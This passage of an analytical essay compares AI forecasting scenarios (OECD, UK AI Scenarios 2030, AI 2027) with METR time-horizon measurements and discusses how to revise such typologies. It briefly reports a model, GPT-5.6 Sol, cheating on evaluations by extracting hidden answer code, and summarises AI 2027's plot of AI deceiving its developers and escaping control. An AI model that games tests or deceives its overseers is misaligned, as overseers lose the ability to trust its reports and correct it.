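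The figures for rapid progress are probably too low now. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 had raised their estimates of AI's impact since the previous summer. Even then, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. While the survey was running, METR measured an 80% time horizon of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less.

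Forecasters can also use the types as conditions for other forecasts. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress was slow, and $70 billion if it was rapid. A police force could put those figures into a table of policies and types. The same experts put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress.

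The catastrophe figures deserve less trust than the others. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no validated method produces such numbers, and that a government should be able to justify burdensome restrictions to citizens who doubt them. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. Cybercrime forecasters, by contrast, can learn from their mistakes because the FBI publishes new figures every year.

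Probabilities for AI progress may still leave out most of what an economic ministry needs to know. If progress is rapid, the median economist in Karger and Kuusela's survey expects growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15% by 2030. The two differ partly because the scenario assumes people use AI widely, while the survey described only what AI could do. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to have different effects, and less because they expected it at different times. A ministry that tested its budget against four rates of AI progress, with one economic forecast for each, would therefore miss the larger source of uncertainty.

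### Why overlapping types cannot share out 100%

Probabilities must add up to 100% only if exactly one of the outcomes has to happen. The UK scenarios don't meet this condition. According to *AI Scenarios 2030*, the real future will probably include elements of each scenario, and could move from one to another. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to widespread attacks using open models, as in Open Frontier, and a 70% chance to a labour market that adapts well, as in Augmented Growth. The total of 110% is not a mistake, because both could happen in the same world. The future might also resemble none of the five scenarios, so their probabilities could also add up to less than 100%.

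One solution is to ask which type will be the closest match. Karger and colleagues asked which of the three descriptions a panel of experts would choose in 2030, and checked that each person's probabilities added up to one. But the wording needs care. *Introducing LEAP*, a 2025 post about the institute's expert panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader objected that this was only the chance of rapid progress being the best match, and the institute agreed to correct it. The same reader pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description, which is different from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. Someone who is certain that 60% of the panel will choose slow progress and 40% moderate progress would give slow progress a 100% chance of winning the vote, not 60%.

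Another solution is to define the types by thresholds on a measured quantity. For example, the types could depend on the longest software tasks that AI completes with 80% success at the end of 2030:

- under 8 hours
- 8 hours or more, but under 80
- 80 hours or more, but under 800
- 800 hours or more.

Every possible measurement falls into exactly one of these ranges, so they form a partition and their probabilities must add up to 100%. The definition should also name the test and say what happens if the test can't measure such long tasks, perhaps by adding a fifth category for "no valid measurement". To include jobs, forecasters could split each of the five categories by whether unemployment is above 6%, which would give ten categories that still don't overlap.

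Like CFG's yes-or-no factors, thresholds can separate worlds that are practically the same, such as one where AI manages 79-hour tasks and one where it manages 81-hour tasks. The probability of a type in a partition also doesn't apply to the story written for that type. If forecasters give the second range a 30% chance, that estimate doesn't cover details in its story, such as court cases over inherited property.

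Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, wrote four scenarios set in 2030 and then asked forecasters for probabilities on specific questions rather than on the scenarios. Readers can see which developments the forecasters expect without deciding whether a whole scenario has come true. Only five or six forecasters answered the average question, so the results are rough.

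### How detail makes stories more convincing

Adding an event to a story can never make the whole story more likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

The condition about earlier steps matters because if each of the ten steps had an 80% chance on its own, but all had a common cause, the chance of the whole story could be as high as 80%.

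People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a simpler one that it contains. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

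Experts make the same mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

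A well-written AI scenario gives its readers many such reasons, so a vivid account of a take-off may lead them to overestimate the chance of that particular story and pay too little attention to others. Asking for a count instead of a percentage can help. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the share of people making the error fell from 65% to 25% when they had to say how many men out of 100 fitted each description. A workshop leader could ask, "Out of 100 possible futures, how many include all these events?"

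It would also be a mistake to dismiss a type because one story about it is unlikely. AI could take off in many different ways, so a take-off might have a 20% chance even if every published account of one has a chance below 1%. A story can be useful without coming true in full. If the ten steps were independent, there would be a 68% chance that at least eight of them happen.

The best argument for detail is that it gives critics something definite to attack. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to be concrete in *AI 2027* for this reason, and planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The claim "AI may create legal problems for the tax authority" is hard to dispute, but a lawyer could challenge the story about inherited property by pointing out that existing law already protects people who follow official advice. The authority could then replace the mistaken turning point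 before relying on the scenario.

Writers can keep this advantage and limit the harm by marking the steps that a decision depends on. If the tax authority's choice depends only on the first three steps of the ten-step story, the relevant probability is 0.8³, or 51%, and the other seven steps can be wrong without affecting the choice.

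## Comparing the types with the observed course of AI

A plan that changes with the type of trajectory works only if someone identifies which type AI's actual course resembles. To do this, analysts can choose a date, a set of indicators and the thresholds between types before looking at new data. On that date, they record AI's score on each indicator and measure how far the resulting profile is from each type. If two types are about equally close, they report a tie.

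The rule for scoring cheating can determine which type of trajectory the results support. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. On the OECD's steady curve, AI would reach these time horizons in February 2027, September 2028 and October 2029. An analyst who chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore support almost any type. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, but METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

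### Distance between profiles

The simplest measure of distance adds up the differences between two profiles:

distance = w₁|o₁ − t₁| + w₂|o₂ − t₂| + … + w₉|o₉ − t₉|

Here o is the observed score on an indicator, t is the type's score, and w is the weight the analyst gives that indicator. Suppose a panel scores AI in mid-2030 on the nine indicators that Hobbs and colleagues used, and all the weights are 1:

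| Indicator | Observed (invented) | Difference from Slows | Difference from Continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Social interaction | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Creativity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 0 | 1 |
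| **Distance** | | **3** | **4** |

The distance is 7 from Progress Stalls and 14 from Progress Accelerates, so the nearest type is Progress Slows.

But the OECD paper scores physical manipulation and robotic intelligence identically in all four types and all eight variants, so including both in effect counts one indicator twice. If each gets half weight, Progress Slows and Progress Continues tie at 3. An employer of accountants, for whom robots don't matter, might give both a weight of zero, which makes Progress Continues the nearest type, at 2 against 3 for Progress Slows. A ministry planning for care workers might double both weights, which makes Progress Slows much nearer, at 3 against 6 for Progress Continues. The four weightings suit different users, and none is neutral. An analyst who publishes a single answer for everyone should at least show how it changes with the weights.

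The result can also depend on a single score. If the panel had given metacognition a 4, the distances would be 4 from Progress Slows and 3 from Progress Continues. With equal weights, changing one score by one level can shift the gap between two types by up to two points, so it makes sense to treat any gap of two points or less as a tie.

Adding up differences also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, but in robotics the step from level 2 to level 3 may be much smaller than the step from level 4 to human level.

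Comparisons made before 2030 are also biased toward Progress Stalls. The types' profiles describe mid-2030, and the scores for Progress Stalls are the same as AI's in late 2024, so AI starts out closest to that type whatever happens later. To avoid this bias, the analyst has to estimate each type's scores on the date of the comparison, because the OECD paper doesn't provide intermediate profiles. In Progress Continues, for instance, problem solving rises from 2 to 4, so at an even pace it would reach 3 around September 2027.

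### Partial membership

When fit is measured as a distance, a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another. The Danish social scientist Jon Kvist used a stricter measure to compare welfare states with ideal types, and explained it in *Fuzzy set ideal type analysis* (2007). In a fuzzy set, a case can belong partly to a category. A score of 1 means it belongs fully, 0 that it doesn't belong at all, and 0.5 that it is as much in as out. A type combines several categories, and a case's membership of the type is the lowest of its scores on them. The score for not belonging to a category is 1 minus the score for belonging to it.

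Suppose AI scores 0.9 for fast progress and 0.2 for having a single leading developer:

| Type | Calculation | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, several leaders | min(0.9, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Fast progress, one leader | min(0.9, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| Slow progress, several leaders | min(0.1, 0.8) | 0.1 |
| Slow progress, one leader | min(0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 |

At most one of these types can score above 0.5. If none does, the case is on a boundary, and the analyst should say so. The score of 0.8 is a degree of resemblance, not a probability.

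Analysts use most of their judgment in turning measurements into scores. A four-month doubling time counts as fast progress if they set the 0.5 point at seven months, but it scores exactly 0.5, and so is ambiguous, if they set that point at four months. Kvist set such points from knowledge of the subject rather than from an average of the cases, which would change whenever someone added a case. For AI trajectories, there is only one case to average.

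Taking the lowest score works well when a type has two or three essential properties, but badly when it has nine uneven ones. An AI that matched humans at all cognitive work but controlled robots clumsily would score very low for Progress Accelerates because of its robotics score alone. Distance is probably a better measure for the OECD's profiles, and fuzzy membership is probably better for typologies that cross a few dimensions.

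### How the OECD's software figures have fared

No panel has published scores for late 2026 on all nine indicators, but METR has kept measuring software horizons. *AI Scenarios 2030* cites METR's figures of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. This 180-fold increase amounts to seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or about one every three months. The OECD's steady type assumes a doubling every seven months.

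The 12-hour figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end implies a doubling every 3.6 months since March 2024, and the high end every 2.3 months. Growth over those two years was clearly faster than the OECD's "current rate".

Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the OECD paper and had already passed the stall curve's 2030 value of 4.6 hours (which the paper gives as 4). It had also passed the other three curves' values for that month, which were all about three and a half hours.

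This comparison mixes two scales, however. The OECD team started from METR's original estimate for GPT-5, which was 137 or 138 minutes. In January 2026, METR changed its set of tasks and raised the estimate for the same model to 214 minutes. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the new set. A fair test should therefore start the curves at 214 minutes, which raises all of them by more than half:

| Horizon in hours | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | METR's estimate |
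|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, original start | at most 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 12 (5.3–66) |
| February 2026, revised start | at most 7.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 12 (5.3–66) |
| June 2026, original start | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 11.3 (5–40) |
| June 2026, revised start | 7.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 11.3 (5–40) |

(The slowing curve is slightly ahead in February only because of how the formula divides up the first doubling.)

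On the revised scale, METR's best estimates are still above all four curves, but the error range for February includes the stall's ceiling of 7.1 hours, and the range for GPT-5.6 Sol in June includes all four curves. METR (2026) also found that reasonable alternatives to its fitted curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A 35% reduction would bring the February estimate down to 7.8 hours, just above the stall's ceiling.

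More testing with the same tasks would not have helped much, because METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the mix of tasks often makes a time-horizon estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI's abilities were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

### Level and shape

Progress Stalls combines an assumption about level (AI stays roughly where it was in 2025) with one about shape (the curve goes flat).

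The level of capability in the OECD's stall scenario has turned out to be too low. In that scenario, AI manages some university-level mathematics but struggles with new problems. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2026 AI had helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Unless people lose access to the systems they already have, AI in 2030 will be well above its 2025 level.

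AI could still stop improving in 2027 or 2028, at a much higher level than the OECD's stall scenario assumes. Measurements can rule out a low ceiling soon after AI passes it, but no measurement made in 2026 can rule out a plateau that starts later. An official who dropped "stall" from the list instead of revising it would also discard the possibility that investment collapses next year.

AI may also have passed the software horizon of 58 hours that Progress Slows projects for mid-2030. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reproduces Benjamin Todd's estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours with 80% success. Since 50% horizons have usually been four to six times longer than 80% horizons, this would mean a 50% horizon of at least 120 hours. But Todd inferred the figure from Anthropic's index of its models' general ability, using a rule of thumb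 that the horizon doubles with every five-point gain on such an index, which nobody has checked on tasks this long.

Time horizons measured on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The 50% horizon was therefore probably under four hours, which is below even the stall's figure. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon was about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

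Part of this gap comes from how task times are measured. METR's times are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on some repairs. If OpenAI's estimates are for people who know their projects, a task that takes them two and a half hours might take a newcomer 12 to 45 hours. The rest of the gap is probably real, since METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can mark, and much research has neither. The OpenAI data don't support the stall either. The success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March 2026 and had doubled by October, so AI was still improving on this measure too.

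### Whether progress is steady or accelerating

Whether AI progress counts as steady or accelerating depends on the scale, so an analyst has to choose a scale first. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen roughly linearly. Linear growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, which doubles at regular intervals. If the index starts rising twice as fast, the doubling time halves, for example from seven months to three and a half.

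The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Taking other evidence into account, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's help with research explained about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez gives a range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall figure, and adds that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version, so outsiders have to take that number on trust.

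The result also depends on which models an analyst can see. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone can be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. Only the unreleased models rule out that reading. A government that relied on public tests could have recorded steady progress in the same months that Anthropic recorded acceleration.

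Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be right if AI's contribution grew in the autumn, or if AI had been contributing all along but only offset the growing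 difficulty of finding other improvements. The index, which showed no acceleration, is stronger evidence than an executive's remark about successful products.

OpenAI's figures fit either type. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%), so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as the OECD's steady rate, but the period is too short to show whether the rate was rising. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest.

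METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers some evidence about the mechanism. People had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster, and METR randomly gave some of them Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Better models can thus make AI researchers considerably more productive, as Progress Accelerates assumes. However, this was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure, and much of AI research consists of deciding what is worth trying. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI. The six included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index, but none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

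Anthropic's speed-up may also have other causes. Naam argues that much of it came from the company catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain a large part. This does not flatly contradict METR, which reached a firm conclusion only about training compute. METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and thought these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

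Progress Slows fits this evidence worst. The other two scenarios are best treated as tied, because progress has probably accelerated at one leading company, a second says its progress hasn't, and the published data from a third can't settle the question. The future could still fall outside the range between the OECD's two curves. On the accelerating curve, the doubling time doesn't fall to three months until February 2029. If the pace of 2024 to early 2026 continued, AI would move faster than that curve for most of the decade, but an analyst who looked only at the shape of the trajectory would still classify it as Progress Continues.

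### Grading a single path

Another way to compare a scenario with reality is to check its predictions one by one. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, suits this because it describes a single path in detail, almost month by month. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up AI research. During 2027, its systems progress from automating all coding to superintelligence. That autumn, the company finds signs that its AI is deceiving it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and AI eventually kills almost everyone, while in the other it slows down and builds AI it can control.

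The scenario's makers graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they calculated how fast reality had moved compared with the story. Some of the results were:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
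| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The graders estimate that, overall, AI has progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that coding agents would start to change programmers' work. The graders admit that some predictions were easy, such as the passage on how developers train models, which was already true when they wrote it.

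The 65% figure depends heavily on how the predictions are combined. It comes from averaging within categories first and then across them. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than measures of what AI can do. That argument is reasonable, but it is still a choice of weights, and the choice affects the projected dates. If reality moves at 65% of the story's pace, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028.

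The comparison can also depend on which record of the scenario's prediction is used. AI Futures Project found that coding horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace implied by its original model but 0.66 times the pace in its published chart, which differed from the model because of an error.

Stretching the timetable assumes that AI is following the same trajectory, only more slowly. The graders allow for the possibility that it isn't, since they first check whether events are roughly on track and only then adjust the speed. But a pace of 65% in 2025 would be consistent with either a late take-off or a plateau in 2028. The graders expected slower growth in computing power and staff, so they moved the take-off to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

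A grade of a scenario's accuracy also goes out of date. At the end of 2025, AI's contribution to AI research was one of the quantities behind schedule. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will speed up this research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which Zvi described as several months ahead of the scenario. That lead is doubtful, because METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which leaves a factor of roughly 1.8. Still, AI's contribution had gone from clearly behind schedule to close to the predicted level in ten months.

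Even a perfect score for 2025 would support both endings of *AI 2027* equally, because they share every event up to the autumn of 2027. The scenario's good record therefore doesn't support the claim that AI will kill people, which rests on a later part of the story that nobody has tested. The good marks also don't favour *AI 2027* over other scenarios, because revenue growth and better coding agents would fit almost any account in which progress continued. A correct prediction would favour it only if the other scenarios got the same point wrong.

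### Types that stay alike for decades

In other fields, scenarios have taken far longer to diverge. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model of the world's population, economy and resources to show how growth might end. Nearly fifty years later, Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared four of the model's scenarios with data on population, food, industrial output, pollution and other variables.

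Two scenarios fitted the data about equally well. In one, the world has twice the natural resources assumed in the standard run, keeps growing as usual, and then collapses because of pollution. In the other, exceptionally rapid advances in technology prevent a collapse, though output still declines. The scenario with the mildest declines, in which people deliberately limit growth, fitted worst, but it often differed little from the data. The model's scenarios diverge much more after 2020, so decades of data had not shown whether the world was on the path to collapse.

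The type closest to the data also changed between comparisons. In Graham Turner's earlier comparisons, the data best matched the standard run, in which resources run short. In Herrington's comparison, which used newer data, the standard run was no longer among the two closest matches. Small changes in the data can reorder scenarios that lie close together, so this does not necessarily mean that the world switched trajectories.

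The scenarios stay similar for so long because they start from the same past and differ mainly in limits that take effect late. The OECD's types have a similar structure, in which shortages of data or electric power might slow AI, but only towards 2030.

The wait should be shorter for AI. If a measured horizon can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, two curves have to differ by a factor of four before a single measurement can reliably tell them apart. Under the OECD's formulas, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates reach that point in December 2028, and Progress Slows and Progress Continues in March 2029. A series of measurements could separate them sooner because random errors partly cancel out, but errors from the choice of tasks would not, since every model takes the same test. This timetable also depends on somebody building tests with much longer tasks, because Progress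 Continues would be at 98 hours in December 2028, three times the length of the longest task in METR's early-2026 set. A ministry that has to set its training budget in early 2028 should expect to do so while at least two of the types still can't be told apart.

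## Revising a typology after the world has moved

By late 2026, the best AI had passed the level at which the OECD's Progress Stalls was supposed to flatten out. When a typology and the world disagree like this, its makers can respond in four ways:

| Response | When to use it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Match the world to a different type | Observations have crossed a boundary set in advance, by more than the measurement error | Reacting to noise |
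| Move the scale | The world has passed one end of the scale, so the scores no longer separate the futures that matter | Old and new scores look comparable when they aren't |
| Change a type's profile | Evidence shows that one of its scores was wrong, or that the properties it combines don't go together | Adjusting the type until it fits whatever happened |
| Replace the type | It can no longer occur by the horizon date, or it leads to the same decisions as another type | Losing an unlikely but dangerous future |

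It makes sense to try these options in this order, since the later ones change more of the typology. For Progress Stalls, matching the world to another type isn't enough, because AI could still stop improving in 2028 and no OECD type would describe the result. The OECD could solve this by changing the profile to keep the plateau but raise its level.

Changing profiles is also easier to abuse than the other responses. An analyst who rewrites the "slow progress" profile every year to include whatever AI did that year will never find the type mistaken.

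### What the UK team changed

The UK's revision of June 2026 used three of the four responses at once. It moved the scales, changed the profiles of four scenarios, and replaced the fifth. It also split job losses from adoption, which gave six uncertainties instead of five. The table compares the scores in the two editions, with a high score for access again meaning more open:

| 2023 scenario → 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Job losses |
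|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 | new: 1 |
| AI "Wild West" → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | new: 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 | new: 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 | new: 5 |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

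The fifth scenario of 2023, Unpredictable Advanced AI, has no row because the team merged it into Take-Off.

Some of the largest changes don't appear in the scores. In Knife's Edge, employers use AI mainly to assist their staff, some introduce shorter working weeks, and few jobs disappear overall. In Take-Off, unemployment rises above recession levels, but the table omits this reversal because the 2023 edition didn't score job losses separately. Safety also falls from 4 to 1, and control of the best AI passes from a private company to a partnership between US companies and their government. Take-Off is therefore closer to a new type than to an update of an old one.

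### One score on two scales

In GO-Science's 2023 edition, the lowest capability score meant gradual improvement in AI that answers requests under human oversight. *AI Scenarios 2030* defines the ends of each scale relative to the present and to what could plausibly happen by 2030. A capability score of 1 now means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. AI at this level writes nearly all code and, in fields such as software engineering, completes tasks that would take a skilled person days.

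On the 2023 scale, the AI in Slow Burn would probably score 3 or 4. It deals with people and services on a user's behalf, and teams of AI agents plan and check each other's work, which goes far beyond answering requests. But it falls short of the old 5, an early AGI that improves itself and acts in the physical world, because people still have to step in from time to time and its robots can do only repetitive tasks in places like factories. These rough estimates show how far the scale moved:

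| AI described | Capability on the 2023 scale | Capability on the 2026 scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | below 1 |
| The best AI of June 2026 | 2 or 3 | below 1 |
| Slow Burn | 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 or above | 5 |

Comparing scores across the editions can therefore give the wrong answer even about the direction of change. The capability score falls from 3 in "Wild West" to 1 in Open Frontier, although the AI in Open Frontier is much more powerful. It can run cyberattacks that last for weeks, while the AI in "Wild West" is best at producing convincing videos, text and cloned voices. The team lowered the score to show that progress had slowed.

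The cooperation scale moved the other way, because the team made its top score easier to reach. In 2023, a 5 meant that countries shared resources, aligned their regulations and fought less. In 2026, it means that they agree on AI standards but still compete and build AI weapons. Augmented Growth's 5 might have been a 3 or 4 on the 2023 scale.

The team had good reason to move the capability scale. On the old one, every plausible future would now score between about 3 and 5, leaving two of the five levels unused. But a serious drawback of a relative scale is that its lowest score can never turn out to be too low. Whatever AI can do by 2029, the slowest future that still seems plausible will get a 1. The new scale also has no score for the AI of mid-2026, so it can't represent a complete stall from then.

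The team could reduce both problems by publishing an absolute measure next to each score, such as the length of tasks AI can complete. It could also rescore the 2023 scenarios on the new scale, so that departments that based plans on them could see what had changed.

### How reliable the scores are

*AI Scenarios 2030* scores access in Slow Burn as 3 in the scenario itself, but Annex C, which compares the editions, lists a rise from 1 to 2. This may be only an editing slip, and a single discrepancy can't show how often scorers would disagree. But readers can't tell which score is right, because the scales define only 1 and 5. The scenario has low prices and a narrower gap between open and closed models, which suggest a 3, but many start-ups have also collapsed while the largest companies survived, which suggests a 2.

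Ten of the 20 scores that appear in both editions changed, six of them by only one point. Since the two figures for Slow Burn also differ by one point, a reader shouldn't attach much meaning to those six changes. Annex C leaves out four of the six: lower capability and security in Transformation Economy, and more open access and lower adoption in Take-Off.

CFG is more open about this problem, warning that its grid's dimensions are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate. A typology that uses numbers needs more than a warning, and its makers could define the middle of each scale as well as the ends, then ask two people who didn't write the scenarios to score them independently. If their scores often differed by a point, a three-level scale would reflect the precision of the scoring better than a five-level one.

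### What the merger lost and the new scenario added

According to Annex C, the team merged Unpredictable Advanced AI with Knife's Edge because the two overlapped, but judging by their scores, they overlapped little. The two scenarios were 11 points apart when their differences on the five uncertainties of 2023 are added up, the second-largest distance among the ten possible pairs. Unpredictable Advanced AI was much closer to Wild West, at 5 points. The merged scenarios did share a theme, the danger that very capable AI might escape human control.

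The merger kept that theme but left no scenario that combines the highest capability with open access. Unpredictable Advanced AI had both, with independent developers releasing the most capable AI for anyone to use. In Take-Off, a US partnership controls the most capable AI, while Open Frontier has open access but the lowest capability. The missing combination may be unlikely, but it isn't far-fetched given the report's estimate that open models match the best closed ones after about three months. A police force preparing for criminals with very powerful open models would have to write its own scenario.

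Elsewhere, the revision filled gaps. None of the 2023 scenarios combined controlled access with low safety, but Take-Off does. Augmented Growth adds close cooperation, even after allowing for the easier scale. Other combinations are still missing, such as open access with high safety.

The team deliberately left out favourable futures in 2023, but later added Augmented Growth to balance risks and opportunities. They added it because they had changed what the set was for, not in response to events. The report that introduced it describes global tensions as the highest since the aftermath of the Second World War. A team can change a typology's purpose, but it should say so, or readers may assume that a good outcome has become more likely.

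*AI Scenarios 2030* states that it used the same method as in 2023, but it describes eliminating combinations, and the vote that followed, only for the original set. Workshops and peer reviewers tested the content of the new scenarios, but the paper reports no new consistency check. Six uncertainties with two ends each give 60 pairs of values, and the 2023 check did not cover the 20 pairs that involve job losses.

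A new check might have raised questions about at least one scenario. Annex B, which sets out the evidence on each uncertainty, argues that no country can guarantee security alone and that weak cooperation is likely to undermine it. Yet Transformation Economy scores 4 for security and 1 for cooperation. This combination is possible, because companies might make their own systems safe without a treaty, but it deserves a borderline mark and a written explanation. In 2023, the experts thought close cooperation fitted best with safe AI and high use. Augmented Growth has all three, so it would probably have passed.

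### When a type is no longer plausible

Climate scientists have long argued about what to do with a type that has become implausible. The type is RCP8.5, a pathway in which greenhouse gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre by 2100, and coal use roughly quintuples over the century. According to RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), researchers set out in 2007 to choose a few pathways that would cover 99% of the scenarios already published, and RCP8.5 was at the high end.

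Many people nonetheless called it "business as usual". In *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, Pielke (2026) quotes two prominent scientists who still defended that description in 2021, on the grounds that the pathway assumed no climate policies. In April 2026, the committee that designs scenarios for climate models published a new set without emissions that high. It judged that cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions had made them implausible.

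Pielke takes this as an admission that tens of thousands of research papers rest on "a foundation of sand". RealClimate replies that scientists replace the scenarios for every round of modelling, partly because each new set must start from current observations. President Trump declared "good riddance" to the pathway, and Prater (2026), in *Factcheck*, disputes his claims about it.

RealClimate is right that a new set was due, but an update doesn't have to lower the top of the range. The committee lowered it on grounds of plausibility. Pielke goes too far in saying the old scenarios describe "impossible futures", since the committee only called them implausible.

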